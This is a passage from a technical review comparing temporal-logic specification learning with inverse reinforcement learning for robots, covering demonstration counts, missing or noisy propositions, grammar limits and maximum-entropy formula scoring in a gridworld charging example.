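Two papers directly compare their results with IRL numerically. *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, 2021) compares its method with maximum causal entropy IRL on grids with obstacles and two standard problems: FrozenLake, where an agent has to cross ice without falling into holes, and Mountain Car, where a car has to reach a flag. The 2023 paper covers simulated robot arms and several newer methods. The table shows how many demonstrations each method used.

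| Year | Task | With formulas supplied | IRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5 × 5 grid | 3 | 70 |
| 2021 | 7 × 7 grid | 5 | 150 |
| 2021 | FrozenLake, 4 × 4 | 4 | 150 |
| 2021 | FrozenLake, 8 × 8 | 5 | 800 |
| 2021 | Mountain Car | 2–3 | 10–20 |
| 2023 | Arm reaches a position | 5 | 50 |
| 2023 | Surgical arm reaches a needle | 5 | 100 |
| 2023 | Arm places a cube | 5 | 4–16 |
| 2023 | Arm opens a door | 5 | 4–16 |

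These large differences come from an uneven comparison, because the formula methods started with much more information. In the 2021 grid experiments, a person wrote formulas requiring the robot to always avoid obstacles and eventually reach the goal. Those formulas specify nearly the whole task, and an ordinary planner given them and a map could have solved the grids without demonstrations. The IRL learner had to infer from demonstrations that obstacles were bad and the goal was good. During training, Puranic and colleagues also used the formulas to adjust the robot's reward and to stop any attempt that broke a safety rule.

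In other respects IRL had the advantage, because all of its demonstrations in the 2021 comparison were optimal, while the formula method also learned from bad and incomplete ones. IRL still recovered a less accurate reward, and it failed on a task with two goals in sequence. But Puranic and colleagues judged accuracy by comparing the learned reward with a reference reward. They did not count how many of the resulting runs a person would reject, the measure that matters for misspecification.

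The robot-arm figures call for more caution. The numbers for the competing methods appear to come from other papers, not from new tests under the same conditions. The 50 demonstrations for reaching a position are the number an earlier study used, not the minimum needed. For the cube and the door, the 2023 paper's results table lists 16 demonstrations for IRL, but its text gives a range of 4 to 16, with less stable learning at the lower end. Using five demonstrations is hardly an advantage over using four.

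With the formula method, the robot placed the cube correctly in 96% of 100 test configurations and opened the door in all 100, although only four of the five cube demonstrations and three of the five door demonstrations had succeeded. These experiments show that a correct formula can replace many demonstrations. But because Puranic and colleagues assume that the formulas accurately represent the task, the experiments can't show that formulas contain fewer mistakes.

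Kasenberg and Scheutz learned their formulas from behaviour but didn't run inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) for comparison. They acknowledge that IRL "may easily recover these reward functions" in both of their test worlds, and would probably do so faster. In one world, a vacuum robot had to keep vacuuming until the room was clean. Their program never returned the intended formula in 20 runs with either of its two scoring methods. It returned "the room is always clean" every time, along with "the room is always clean at some later point".

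Kasenberg and Scheutz argue that "the room is always clean" describes the robot better than their own formula, because it is shorter and leads to identical behaviour. That is reasonable if the robot can clean only by vacuuming, but less so if it could also push the dirt into the next room. The method was also slow, with one version taking about nine hours on this world of 77 states and five actions.

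Chou and colleagues argue that IRL struggles with long tasks and new environments, but neither of their papers tests this claim. Their baseline is TeLEx, which also learns formulas. None of these papers compares a formula learner with an IRL learner given the same demonstrations and prior knowledge.

### What a true-or-false formula can't express

The strictness that protects the robot from lava becomes a problem when a requirement isn't absolute. Suppose someone wants the robot to avoid puddles unless stepping in one saves a long walk. The formula "never on blue" makes the robot take a detour of any length, and leaves it with no plan if every route crosses a puddle. Without the formula, the robot ignores puddles. A reward function can express the preference with a small penalty, but that allows the same kind of trade-off that went wrong with lava.

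Speed is also a matter of degree. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues concede that a true-or-false specification can't encode "run as fast as possible", but they suggest that the environment can sometimes give a reason to hurry. If a runner has a 1% chance of losing the race at every step, finishing in 50 steps gives a 61% chance of winning and finishing in 100 gives 37%, so "win the race" is enough to make the runner hurry. Without such a risk, someone has to choose a deadline, and missing it by a second counts as the same failure as missing it by an hour.

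In their 2021 experiments, Puranic and colleagues describe one requirement as reaching the goal as fast as possible, but their formula requires only that the time be no later than a limit at some moment. Read literally, the formula is true of every run, because the clock starts at zero.

Treating all failures as equal can be dangerous when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a robot can take one route with a 90% chance of charging and a 10% chance of falling into lava, or another with an 85% chance of charging and a 15% chance of running out of battery somewhere harmless. Planners that use formulas commonly maximise the probability of satisfying the formula, and such a planner would take the first route. An agent that maximises average reward, with 10 for charging, −100 for lava and 0 for running out of battery, would take the second route, because it averages 8.5 and the first averages −1.

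Researchers who use formulas often reintroduce numbers for these reasons. Kasenberg and Scheutz count violated time steps because a plain true-or-false score can't distinguish a rule that almost always holds from one that never does. Puranic and colleagues compute numerical rewards from their formulas. In the experiments by Chou and colleagues, the formula defines which runs are acceptable and a separate cost function ranks them, for example by favoring shorter movements. This arrangement would handle both hazards in the gridworld, with lava in the formula and puddles in the cost. Someone still has to decide which requirements are absolute. If that person puts lava in the cost function with too small a penalty, the robot will again enter the lava when the detour around it is long enough.

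## What happens when a proposition is missing or detected wrongly?

A formula can keep a robot out of lava only if the robot can tell which tiles are lava. The vocabulary (the list of propositions that formulas may use) might not include a proposition for something the person cares about, or the detector for a proposition might sometimes be wrong.

Most research on formulas does not address missing or wrongly detected propositions. *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (2026), for example, starts from demonstrations and a fixed vocabulary. *PlatoLTL* (2026), which trains agents to follow LTL instructions, assumes that every label is correct. It acknowledges that most work in its field does the same, although real labels would come from imperfect perception.

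### A missing word

Suppose the designer of the charging task leaves out "blue". The propositions are now red, yellow and brown, and a water tile gets the same label as a plain one. Suppose also that every demonstrator happens to cross water, dry off on brown and then charge. The learner sees runs such as plain, plain, brown, yellow, and it can return

H(yellow ⇒ P brown),

which means that the robot has never been on yellow without having been on brown first. The rule sounds sensible and fits all the data.

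The rule wrongly rejects the run plain, yellow, in which the robot stays dry and has no reason to visit brown. It also wrongly accepts the run brown, blue, yellow, in which the robot dries off before crossing the water and then charges while wet. In a grid without brown tiles, no run can satisfy both this rule and the requirement to charge, so the planner finds no plan, even if the grid has no water. If the shortest route crosses brown before water, the planner reports success, but the robot charges while wet.

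No other formula over these three words would be right, however rich the grammar, because none can separate the runs "brown, blue, yellow" and "brown, plain, yellow". The two runs have identical labels, but the person wants only the second, which avoids water. To stop the robot from ever charging while wet, the designer would have to forbid all unlabelled tiles between brown and yellow, because any of them might be water. The robot would then have to step directly from a brown tile onto the charger.

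Reading the formula can't reveal the missing proposition. Another person might have brown tiles that are doormats, and really want the robot to wipe its wheels before charging. This person's demonstrations would have the same labels, so the learner would return the same formula. It would be right for this person but wrong for the first, and a reader couldn't tell from the text which case applies. A careful reader might ask why a dry robot needs to visit brown, but that question relies on knowledge about water, which the formula doesn't mention. Rewording the formula can't fix the rule until someone adds the missing proposition.

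More varied examples can reveal that a proposition is missing. Suppose someone marks one run as good because a dry robot charges, and another as bad because a wet robot charges. If neither robot visited brown, the learner receives "plain, yellow" marked both good and bad, which means that either someone marked a run wrongly or the vocabulary is too small.

A learner that tolerates errors may hide this contradiction. To allow for faulty sensors, Fahim and colleagues require the formula to fit at least one trace that differs from the recorded one in at most k places, where a place is one proposition at one step. This helps when sensors are faulty, and the method recovers formulas closer to the true ones than earlier methods do. But with "blue" missing and k = 1, the learner can keep the wrong formula, "brown before yellow", and fit every example by treating the good run as one where the sensor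 missed a brown tile.

### One wrong reading

Suppose "blue" is back in the vocabulary, but the detectors make mistakes. Some mistakes put the charging task's automaton in the wrong state until a later reading corrects it, and others leave it there permanently.

| Detector's mistake | Effect on the automaton | What corrects it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| reports red on a plain tile | moves to failed | nothing | a good run counts as a failure |
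| misses red | does not move to failed | only another red tile | a bad run counts as a success |
| reports blue on a plain tile | moves from dry to wet | the next brown tile | a needless detour |
| misses blue | stays dry | the next blue tile | the robot charges wet |
| misses brown | stays wet | the next brown tile | the robot dries off twice |
| reports yellow on a plain tile while the robot is dry | moves to charged | nothing | the robot stops without charging |

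Some systems make failure permanent on purpose. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) turns formulas into programs that compute rewards while the agent acts. Once a run violates a safety formula, the program gives zero or a fixed penalty at every remaining step. In the paper's example, a self-driving car that runs a red light should not be able to make up for it later. But if the detector mistakes an amber light for a red one, the car also gets zero or the penalty at every remaining step, even though it didn't run a red light.

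Small error rates add up over a long run. If the red detector gives a false alarm with probability ε at each step, independently of the other steps, the probability of at least one false alarm in n steps is

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

| False alarms | Runs of 100 steps that fail wrongly | Runs of 500 steps that fail wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 readings | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 readings | 10% | 39% |
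| 1 in 10,000 readings | 1% | 5% |

To keep wrongful failures below 1% in runs of 500 steps, the detector can give a false alarm only about once in 50,000 readings. But real errors are often not independent. A camera that mistakes a shiny tile for lava will probably do so every time, so taking another reading doesn't help.

Another problem is that even an accurate detector can often be wrong when it reports a rare event. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a simulated office of 108 squares, two of which have a coffee machine. The coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not a machine is there. If the robot is equally likely to be on any square, true and false reports of coffee occur in the ratio 0.99 × 2 to 0.01 × 106, or 1.98 to 1.06, so a report of coffee has only a 65% chance of being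 right. For something that occupies a single square, an equally good sensor would be wrong in more than half of its positive reports.

### Experiments with unreliable detectors

An agent can keep a probability for each state of the automaton instead of treating every report as certain, but *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that the obvious way of doing this can fail badly. In one test, a robot has to dig up gold and take it to a depot, but can't reliably distinguish gold from worthless iron pyrite. Suppose it thinks a square has a 30% chance of containing gold. If it treats each dig there as independent evidence, its belief that it has gold rises to 51% after two digs and 97% after ten. The square either has gold or doesn't, so the belief should stay at 30%. Agents trained with this method dug repeatedly in the same place.

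In another test, a cleaning robot starts outside a kitchen where each of three chores has a one-in-three chance of being done already. After the robot waits outside for ten steps, the same method gives a 98% probability that any given chore has been done. The trained robot wandered outside and never did the chores.

A simpler method, which accepts whatever is more likely than not, failed in a different test. A car with only a forward-facing camera had to collect a package without running a red light. When the car reversed through the junction, it couldn't see the light. Because the light was red less than half the time, the method recorded that the car had not run a red light, and the car learned to reverse through the junction even at red. The method that had kept the cleaning robot out of the kitchen worked well because it kept track of the possibility that the light was red, and with it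 the car learned to face the junction and wait for green.

Li and colleagues propose training a model to predict the automaton's state directly from everything the agent has observed so far. Agents using these predictions performed almost as well as agents given the true labels. Agents that ignored the task's structure learned little in any of the four test environments, so the structure helped even when detectors were unreliable. But the model works for only one automaton, so it needs new training data, labelled with the true states, whenever the task changes. A detector for red lights, by contrast, can be reused in any formula about red lights.

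These experiments gave the agent a correct automaton. In *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*, Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024) had the agent learn the automaton as well, in the simulated office. The easiest task was to fetch coffee and take it to the office while avoiding decorations. They varied the noise so that a sensor's positive reports were true 90%, 80% or 50% of the time. When only the sensor for the first event was noisy, the agents usually did about as well as agents with a handwritten automaton, though they struggled at the higher noise levels on the hardest task. When all three relevant sensors were noisy in the coffee task, learning at the 50% level did not finish within 24 hours, and the practical limit was about 75%.

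The 2026 paper by Parać and colleagues adds a comparison with a method that treats every label as correct. On the office tasks, that method did well with perfect sensors and poorly with noisy ones. Under noise, it failed to learn the hardest task, which was visiting four places in order. The paper's new method solved this task when 90% of reports were true, but did worse at 80%. In a separate test at the 80% level, agents did well on sequences of up to three places, worse on four and very badly on five. The reason is again that labelling errors accumulate, so longer tasks leave fewer successful runs with correct labels to learn from.

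An 80% sensor is more accurate overall than that figure suggests, because the figure covers only its positive reports. By the arithmetic of the coffee example, a sensor for a single square has to be right in about 99.8% of all readings before 80% of its positive reports are true. Roughly one mistake in 400 readings was therefore enough to make the learner fail on a five-step task.

With all three sensors noisy, the learned automaton outperformed a handwritten one that described the coffee task exactly. At every step there was a small chance that false reports would move the handwritten automaton straight to "done", and over a long run this ended some attempts too early. With the learned automaton, the risk of ending early grew more slowly. Its structure had adapted to the sensors' faults as well as to the task, which makes it harder to understand the task by reading the automaton.

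Both papers assume that the agent always learns for certain whether a run succeeded, from a source other than the detectors, such as a human supervisor. They also assume that correct labels would contain enough information to determine the reward, so they don't cover the case where a necessary proposition is missing.

### The same problem in reward learning

IRL also depends on someone's choice of features. Suppose the learner from the lava example has the feature "brown" instead of "is wet", and every demonstrator again crosses water and dries off. The learner will probably give brown a positive weight, because the demonstrators visit brown in every run. On a map where brown comes before water, the agent can collect its bonus for brown and then charge wet, which is the same failure as with the formula. The reward function does better on a map without brown tiles. The agent still goes to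 the charger, because brown is desirable but not essential, while the formula leaves the robot with no plan.

A neural-network IRL learner can work from raw observations without named features, so it might learn to detect the water by itself. It would still need memory of having been wet, and it would have no separate component for "water" that anyone could test.

One advantage of named propositions is that people can test each detector separately on labelled examples before a robot relies on it. Li and colleagues did this and found that the detectors for running a red light and for finished chores were unreliable. In their 2026 paper, Parać and colleagues trained simple classifiers as detectors for the office environment and gave each an F1 score, which is 1 if a detector finds every instance and raises no false alarms. The average score was 0.95 for mail, 0.94 for coffee and 0.72 for the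 office itself, but only 0.59 for the decorations that the robot had to avoid. Using these detectors, the robot did not reach the best possible performance with either automaton, handwritten or learned. An engineer can use the scores to decide which detector to fix first.

Such tests have limits. It takes about 150,000 labelled readings without a false alarm to confirm with 95% confidence that a detector gives fewer than one false alarm in 50,000. The examples also have to resemble the situations that the agent will seek out. A red-light detector could get a perfect score on cars driving forwards and still be useless to a car that has learned to reverse. Testing the existing detectors also can't show that "blue" is missing, so someone has to check the list of words for omissions.

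### Learning the propositions too

If people might choose the wrong propositions, a program could learn them together with the formula. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier methods that do this for continuous signals. Whether people can read the result depends on which kinds of propositions the program is allowed to learn.

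Thresholds on measured quantities stay readable. In *ILCL* (2025), a method for learning temporal constraints from demonstrations, every basic statement compares one state variable with a constant, such as "the height is below 0.3". Anyone who knows the variable can understand the statement. But the method can only use the variables it has, so it can't form a proposition about water if none of them depends on water.

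Olivieri, Lasca and colleagues (2026), in *Do It for HER*, allow more complicated conditions, though a person writes them. They object that most work treats the labelling function as a black box, which "undermines the interpretability of the logical formulas". A reader who sees "the robot is at the object" doesn't know how close the robot has to be. They put the definition into the formula itself, for example

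(x − x₀)² + (y − y₀)² < r²,

which means that the robot is less than a distance r from the object. A general-purpose solver checks the condition, so nobody has to write a separate detector program. This makes a badly chosen r visible, but the robot still has to measure its position correctly.

Propositions learned from raw images are much harder to interpret. In *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, Dewidar and Umili (2025) train a neural network to turn each observation into one of several symbols, while also learning an automaton that predicts the reward from those symbols. The system needs no formula or labels. On navigation tasks, it generally earned more reward than agents with an ordinary neural memory, especially on tasks that required avoiding certain items.

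In principle, learning to predict reward could supply a missing proposition. If robots that charge while wet get a low reward and robots that charge while dry get a high one, the network must treat water differently from plain floor to predict the reward. If every demonstration crossed water and succeeded, the network could predict the reward without making that distinction. Dewidar and Umili also had to tell the system how many symbols the task had, which they admit is unrealistic.

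They describe their method as "far more explainable" than ordinary deep learning because the automaton is small. But its symbols have no names, so a short, exact rule such as "never symbol 3 after symbol 1" means nothing to a reader who doesn't know what the symbols respond to. Someone could collect the images that produce each symbol and try to name it, but the experiments measured reward, not whether people could do this. A symbol might also combine things that people regard as different, if the reward never depends on the difference.

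Another approach keeps the names by starting with the formula. *Time to Reason* (2026) describes training a network on sequences of images, each labelled only by whether it satisfies a known rule, such as "do not package until inspection has been completed" in a simplified factory. The network has to work out which images show an inspection and which show packaging.

The names then come from the rule, but the network may attach them to the wrong things. Suppose that in every training sequence a lamp comes on exactly when an inspection ends. The network could learn to recognise the lamp instead and still get every training answer right. The rule would be unchanged, but a machine following it would package uninspected goods as soon as someone switched on the lamp.

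## What does the grammar of formulas exclude before any demonstration is seen?

Even with the right propositions and perfect detectors, a learner can return only the formulas its grammar allows, which make up its hypothesis class. If the intended task isn't among them, the learner can't find it from any number of demonstrations.

### Why a learner needs a limit

LTL has infinitely many formulas, which *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* lists among the main difficulties of learning tasks from demonstrations. Besides making the search long, this means that some formula will fit almost any set of examples unless the allowed formulas are limited.

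The formula "X brown" separates the good run "blue, brown, yellow" from the bad run "blue, yellow, brown" because only the good run has brown as its second step. *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples* (2024) gives a method for any number of runs. For each good run, the method finds a condition that distinguishes it from each bad run and joins these conditions with "and". It then joins the results for all the good runs with "or". Neider and Roy (2025) point out in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* that such a formula just enumerates differences between the examples and fails to generalise.

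Demonstrations usually include only good runs, so the smallest formula that fits them is "true", which accepts everything. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues avoid this by favouring formulas that random actions rarely satisfy. Without a grammar, though, the best-scoring formula would usually accept only the five recorded runs, and a robot following it could only replay them.

The simplest limit is a maximum formula size. According to *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (2025), this limit keeps the formula short, prevents overfitting and guarantees that the search ends. The search can still be slow. *Learning Temporal Properties is NP-hard* (2023) studies whether any formula up to a given size separates the good runs from the bad, and as its title indicates, no known method answers this quickly in every case.

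### The gridworld grammar, line by line

The grammar for the charging robot has five lines. The table counts the strings that each line can produce, starting from the smallest parts.

| Part | Allowed forms | Strings |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | yellow, red, brown, blue | 4 |
| Literal | a colour, or "not" and a colour | 8 |
| Clause | one literal, two joined by "and", or two joined by "since" | 136 |
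| Condition | one clause, or "if clause, then clause" | 18,632 |
| Formula | "historically" or "once", then a condition | 37,264 |

Removing the formulas that no run could satisfy can't explain the drop from 37,264 strings to 930 candidates, so Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues must also have merged equivalent strings or used a narrower grammar than the printed one.

A formula has a single "historically" or "once" at the front, so the robot can't learn the drying rule and "visit brown at some point" in the same round. Clauses contain only literals, which rules out longer sequences such as "charge, dry off, then charge again". No operator refers to the previous step, so a formula can't express "charge within ten steps".

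The search returned H((yellow ∧ P blue) ⇒ (¬blue S brown)). Strictly, the printed grammar can't produce this string, because it doesn't allow "P blue" inside the brackets. But it can produce an equivalent rule:

H((¬brown S blue) ⇒ ¬yellow).

If the robot has been on blue and hasn't been on brown since, it must not be on yellow.

To find the rule, the program had to calculate the random satisfaction rate (the probability that uniformly random actions satisfy a formula) for 172 candidates, about 18% of the class. Each calculation took 0.4 seconds on average, so together they took roughly 70 of the 95 seconds. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues estimate that checking every candidate would have taken about 5.5 times as long.

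Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues knew what they wanted the robot to learn when they wrote the grammar, and they designed it to include that rule. They also wanted it to include interesting alternatives, such as a rule that the robot should be wet before entering lava. The experiment therefore shows that the search can pick the right rule out of 930 with five demonstrations, but not how often a designer who doesn't know the task in advance would write a grammar that includes the intended rule.

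### The same grammar without "since"

If the designer had left out "since", the grammar would still produce 10,512 strings, but each could only require that every step, or at least one step, meet some condition on its colour. Whether a path satisfied a formula would then depend only on which kinds of tile the robot visited, not their order. With four colours and plain tiles, that leaves at most 60 different rules, not counting those that accept every path or none.

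None of them is the drying rule. If every demonstrator crosses water, dries off and then charges, the learner might return "P brown", meaning "visit brown at some point".

| Run | Drying rule | P brown |
|---|---|---|
| blue, brown, yellow | accepts | accepts |
| plain, yellow | accepts | rejects |
| brown, blue, yellow | rejects | accepts |
| blue, yellow, brown | rejects | accepts |

The formula is short and readable, and it fits all the demonstrations. But a robot following it can charge while wet and visit the drying tile afterwards. The labels contain everything the learner needs, unlike when a proposition is missing, and only the grammar prevents the learner from using them.

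### Other ways to limit the class

Researchers limit their learners in several ways, and each rules out different tasks.

| Limit | What someone fixes in advance | Example of what it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| LTL template | the shape, such as "always, if ? then next ?" | "visit brown at some point" |
| Size bound | the number of operators and propositions | tasks with many separate requirements |
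| STL template | the shape, with numbers left open, such as "always stay at least d metres from the wall" | "except while charging" |
| Decision tree | the kinds of yes-or-no question it can ask | "A before B, whenever they happen", if no question is about order |
| Automaton of completed sub-goals | what its states can record | "dry off again after getting wet again" |

The gaps in a template usually stand for propositions, as in the three-part template of Shah and colleagues. Neider and Roy also describe sketches, in which a gap can stand for an operator or a whole part of the formula.

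Even a grammar that isn't a template can favour a particular task. For the task with the mug and the coffee machine, *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* describes adding two operators, "sequence" and "avoid", because they were relevant. For a task in which a robot arm prepares a drink, Chou and colleagues added "after". The grammar could already express "sequence" using "until", but their method tries shorter formulas first, so it reaches the intended formula sooner with a ready-made operator.

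Size bounds look more neutral, but they become expensive quickly. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, count each operator and each literal as one. With three propositions, their program generated about 536,000 formulas for a bound of 7, 3.9 million for a bound of 8, and 31.4 million for a bound of 9, which took 3.4 gigabytes of memory. The complete charging task has size 15 as written earlier, and a more compact version has size 11:

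H(¬red ∧ ((¬brown S blue) ⇒ ¬yellow)) ∧ P yellow.

At the same rate of growth, a bound of 11 would mean nearly two billion candidates. Starting with the rules about lava and chargers therefore made the robot's learning problem far smaller.

With an STL template, the learner chooses only the numbers, and even the correct template may not be enough to determine them. Chou and colleagues gave TeLEx the correct template and used it to search for the region that explained why a demonstrator had left the straight path to the goal. Repeated attempts produced different regions, each fitting the demonstrations tightly.

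A decision tree classifies runs as good or bad using a series of simple tests, such as whether the speed stays below 2 during the first five seconds. The tree translates into an STL formula that joins these tests with "and", "or" and "not". It can grow to fit complicated data, but it can use only the kinds of test that the designer included.

Automata can express more than LTL. A two-state automaton can check that the robot spends an even number of steps on brown, which no LTL formula can do. *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2020) proves that if runs have a maximum length and there are finitely many reward values, then for any reward that depends on the history of labels, some automaton can reproduce it. The proof gives every possible run its own chain of states. An automaton with no size limit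 can therefore memorise its examples, as a formula with no size limit can.

In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations as Probabilistic Automata*, Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2024) avoid this by letting each state record only which sub-goals the robot has completed. This makes learning fast enough to handle tasks with 12 sub-goals, while a more general automaton learner ran out of time on tasks with more than three. But each sub-goal counts only once. If the sub-goals were the gridworld's colours, the method would treat the runs "blue, brown, yellow" and "blue, brown, blue, yellow" as the same sequence, although the robot charges while wet in the second.

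The order of earlier steps can't affect later ones. Suppose one person places blocks in the order A, B, C, D and another in the order B, A, D, C. Both runs reach the same state once A and B are placed, so the automaton also accepts A, B, D, C. That is useful if the order of A and B doesn't matter, but wrong if D may come before C only when B came before A.

Kasenberg and Scheutz prefer shorter formulas but set no fixed limit on length. Their search still had to stop at some point, and it never returned the intended vacuuming formula.

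### When the right formula is missing

A learner whose class of formulas excludes the intended task often returns a wrong formula without any warning. Roy and Huang's experiments with misleading hints come close to testing this directly. Their learner selects runs on which two candidate formulas disagree and shows them one at a time to a teacher, who labels each as acceptable or not. The teacher was a program that always answered correctly.

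When the learner compared all the candidates without hints, it found a formula equivalent to the intended one in all 100 attempts where runs could contain any sequence of events, and in all 80 attempts in simulated environments such as an office and a taxi service. The researchers then gave it wrong hints about what kind of requirement to look for. The learner searched the formulas that matched the hint first, and looked further only if none of them fit the examples. Success fell to 74 out of 100 for unrestricted runs and 43 out of 80 in the simulated environments. With wrong hints about a specific requirement, which the researchers reported only for unrestricted runs, it fell to 58 out of 100.

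The teacher's correct answers didn't prevent these failures, because the questions only compared candidates with each other. Once the remaining candidates agree, the learner stops, even if all of them are wrong. Some of the failures were harmless, though. In one case the returned formula differed from the intended one only on a run with no steps.

A learner generally needs bad examples to be able to report that no formula fits, because "true" fits any set of good ones. *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* (2022) looks for a formula that is as specific as possible within a size bound, and still returns one when the intended formula is too long. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues' program starts with "false" and replaces it with any candidate that the demonstrators satisfy more often than random actions do. It has no minimum score, so a rule that only three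 of the five demonstrations satisfy could be chosen, as long as random actions satisfy it less often and no other candidate scores higher.

Bad examples make a gap in the grammar detectable. Suppose the learner without "since" receives "blue, brown, yellow" as a good run and "brown, blue, yellow" as a bad one. Both visit the same colours, so none of its formulas can separate them. Several methods can report this:

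- Neider and Roy describe learners that translate the problem into a logic puzzle for a solver. The solver can establish that no formula of a given size fits, though these learners normally respond by trying a larger size.
- *Specification sketching for Linear Temporal Logic* (2022) poses the same question for partial formulas, asking whether any way of filling the gaps fits the examples.
- Roy and Huang's learner returns "failure" if no formula in its largest class fits.
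- Chou and colleagues' program needs only good demonstrations, because it treats any much cheaper run as a bad example. It can find that no candidate is left.

Chou and colleagues point out that demonstrating bad runs can be dangerous because it may mean crashing into obstacles. A person can also label computer-generated runs, as in Roy and Huang's method.

A learner that tolerates errors can hide the fact that the grammar excludes the right formula, just as it can hide a missing proposition. Neider and Roy describe one that returns the smallest formula with the lowest share of misclassified examples. A high share could mean either that the labels are wrong or that the grammar excludes the right formula.

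Testing the finished formula on new random runs may not help either. Roy and Huang tried this on wrong formulas whose errors had a different cause, which was that their learner had compared only three rival formulas at a time. With unrestricted runs, 60 tests exposed all 44 wrong formulas. In the simulated environments, 60 tests exposed only 3 out of 135, and 300 tests exposed 21. The undetected formulas were wrong on at most 0.2% of random runs, but a planner may still choose one of those runs.

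### Is a visible limit better than a hidden one?

Supporters of formulas can reply that people can at least find a written grammar's limits by reading it. The proof that the grammar cannot express order without "since" used only its five lines and no demonstrations, so an engineer could have found the gap before learning began. Neural reward networks rarely allow this. Xu and colleagues describe neural networks as hard for people to interpret, and Baert and colleagues note that it is difficult to extract a task specification from a learned reward.

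This is an advantage over neural networks, but simple reward functions share it. In the lava example, the learner could put weights only on "red", "yellow" and "is wet". Anyone can see from that list that the learner has no weight for being on yellow while wet, so it can't penalise wet charging separately from being wet.

A visible grammar can also be hard to understand. To see that the gridworld grammar contains the drying rule, a reader has to rewrite the rule in a form that the paper doesn't give. Size bounds are even harder to judge, because few people could say how many operators their task needs. Roy and Huang set the bound just above the size of the correct formula, which a real user wouldn't know, and they list removing this assumption as future work.

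A stronger reply is that people can test a grammar before using it. They can write down a few good and bad runs and use a solver to check whether any formula in the class separates them. For the drying rule, the two runs with brown and blue in opposite orders are enough to show that the grammar lacks "since". A large neural network would probably pass this test on any runs, because it can fit almost any labels, so passing would reveal little about the network. But the test finds only the gaps that the chosen runs expose, so someone still has to think of including a run where the robot dries off first and gets wet afterwards.

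## When many formulas fit the demonstrations, what decides between them?

Successful demonstrations always fit the formula "true", which accepts every run. In full LTL, they also fit a formula that accepts only the demonstrated runs, because LTL can describe any finite set of runs exactly (*A Formal Language Approach to Explaining RNNs*, 2020). The intended formula usually lies between these extremes, and the demonstrations alone can't show where.

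Good runs alone can't guarantee that a learner finds exactly the right formula, according to a 1967 result by Gold cited in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*. If the learner has chosen a formula that permits too much, every further good run will fit it too. The learner therefore needs a built-in preference among the formulas that fit. Some learners favour formulas that random behaviour rarely satisfies, and others favour short ones.

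### The maximum-entropy rule

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues prefer the formula that makes the demonstrator look least like someone acting at random. Let p be the share of demonstrations that satisfy a formula φ, and let q be its random satisfaction rate. They assume that the demonstrator satisfies φ with probability p and, following the principle of maximum entropy, assume nothing else about how the demonstrator behaves. This gives the same kind of equation as in maximum-entropy IRL, but with a single feature, φ(ξ), which is 1 if the run ξ satisfies the formula and 0 if it doesn't:

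Pr(ξ) = w(ξ) · exp(λφ(ξ)) / Z.

Here w(ξ) is the probability that the world responds to the run's actions as it did, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The exponential can take only two values, and λ has to be set so that the successful runs have a total probability of p. Solving for λ and Z gives

Pr(ξ) = r(ξ) · p/q if ξ satisfies φ, and
Pr(ξ) = r(ξ) · (1 − p)/(1 − q) if it doesn't,

where r(ξ) is the probability that random actions would produce ξ. The demonstrator is modelled as a random agent whose successes have all become more common by the same factor.

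Since r(ξ) is the same for every formula, it drops out of any comparison. With N demonstrations, the score of a formula is

(p/q)^(Np) · ((1 − p)/(1 − q))^(N(1 − p)).

If all N demonstrations satisfy the formula, its score is (1/q)^N. The formula "true" has q = 1, so its score is 1 for any number of demonstrations.

A formula and its negation get the same score. If nobody ever touches lava, "touch lava at some point" explains the data as well as "never touch lava" does, if we assume the demonstrators always fail. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues therefore exclude any formula that the demonstrators satisfy less often than random actions do. They treat the remaining formulas as equally likely before seeing the demonstrations, so a formula's length makes no difference.

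Suppose five demonstrations satisfy both formula A, with a random satisfaction rate of 0.5, and formula B, with a rate of 0.1. A scores 2⁵ = 32 and B scores 10⁵ = 100,000, so the rule favours B by 5⁵, or 3,125 to 1. Someone who prefers simple formulas could add a prior that halves with each extra symbol, but it would cancel B's advantage only if B were at least 12 symbols longer than A. With ten demonstrations, B would have to be at least 24 symbols longer, because each demonstration multiplies B's advantage by five while the prior stays the same.

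### How a habit becomes a rule

Let A be the drying rule from the charging task and B be "visit brown at some point". If all five demonstrators happen to cross water and dry off, their runs satisfy both formulas. With the rates above, the learner returns B, although a dry robot doesn't need to visit brown. More demonstrators with the same habit make this worse, and after ten, the odds for B are almost ten million to one.

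Adding a demonstrator without the habit helps, but it doesn't rule out B. Suppose a sixth person keeps the robot dry and skips brown. B now fits only five of the six runs, but the rule allows for demonstrators who sometimes fail, so the sixth run can count as a lapse. The table shows how the odds change as more people skip brown.

| Runs that visit brown | Runs that skip it | Odds |
|---|---|---|
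| 5 | 0 | 3,125 to 1 for B |
| 5 | 1 | 116 to 1 for B |
| 5 | 2 | 15 to 1 for B |
| 5 | 3 | 2.7 to 1 for B |
| 5 | 4 | 1.6 to 1 for A |

It takes four people without the habit to outweigh five with it. A learner that required every demonstration to fit would have dropped B after the first of those four.

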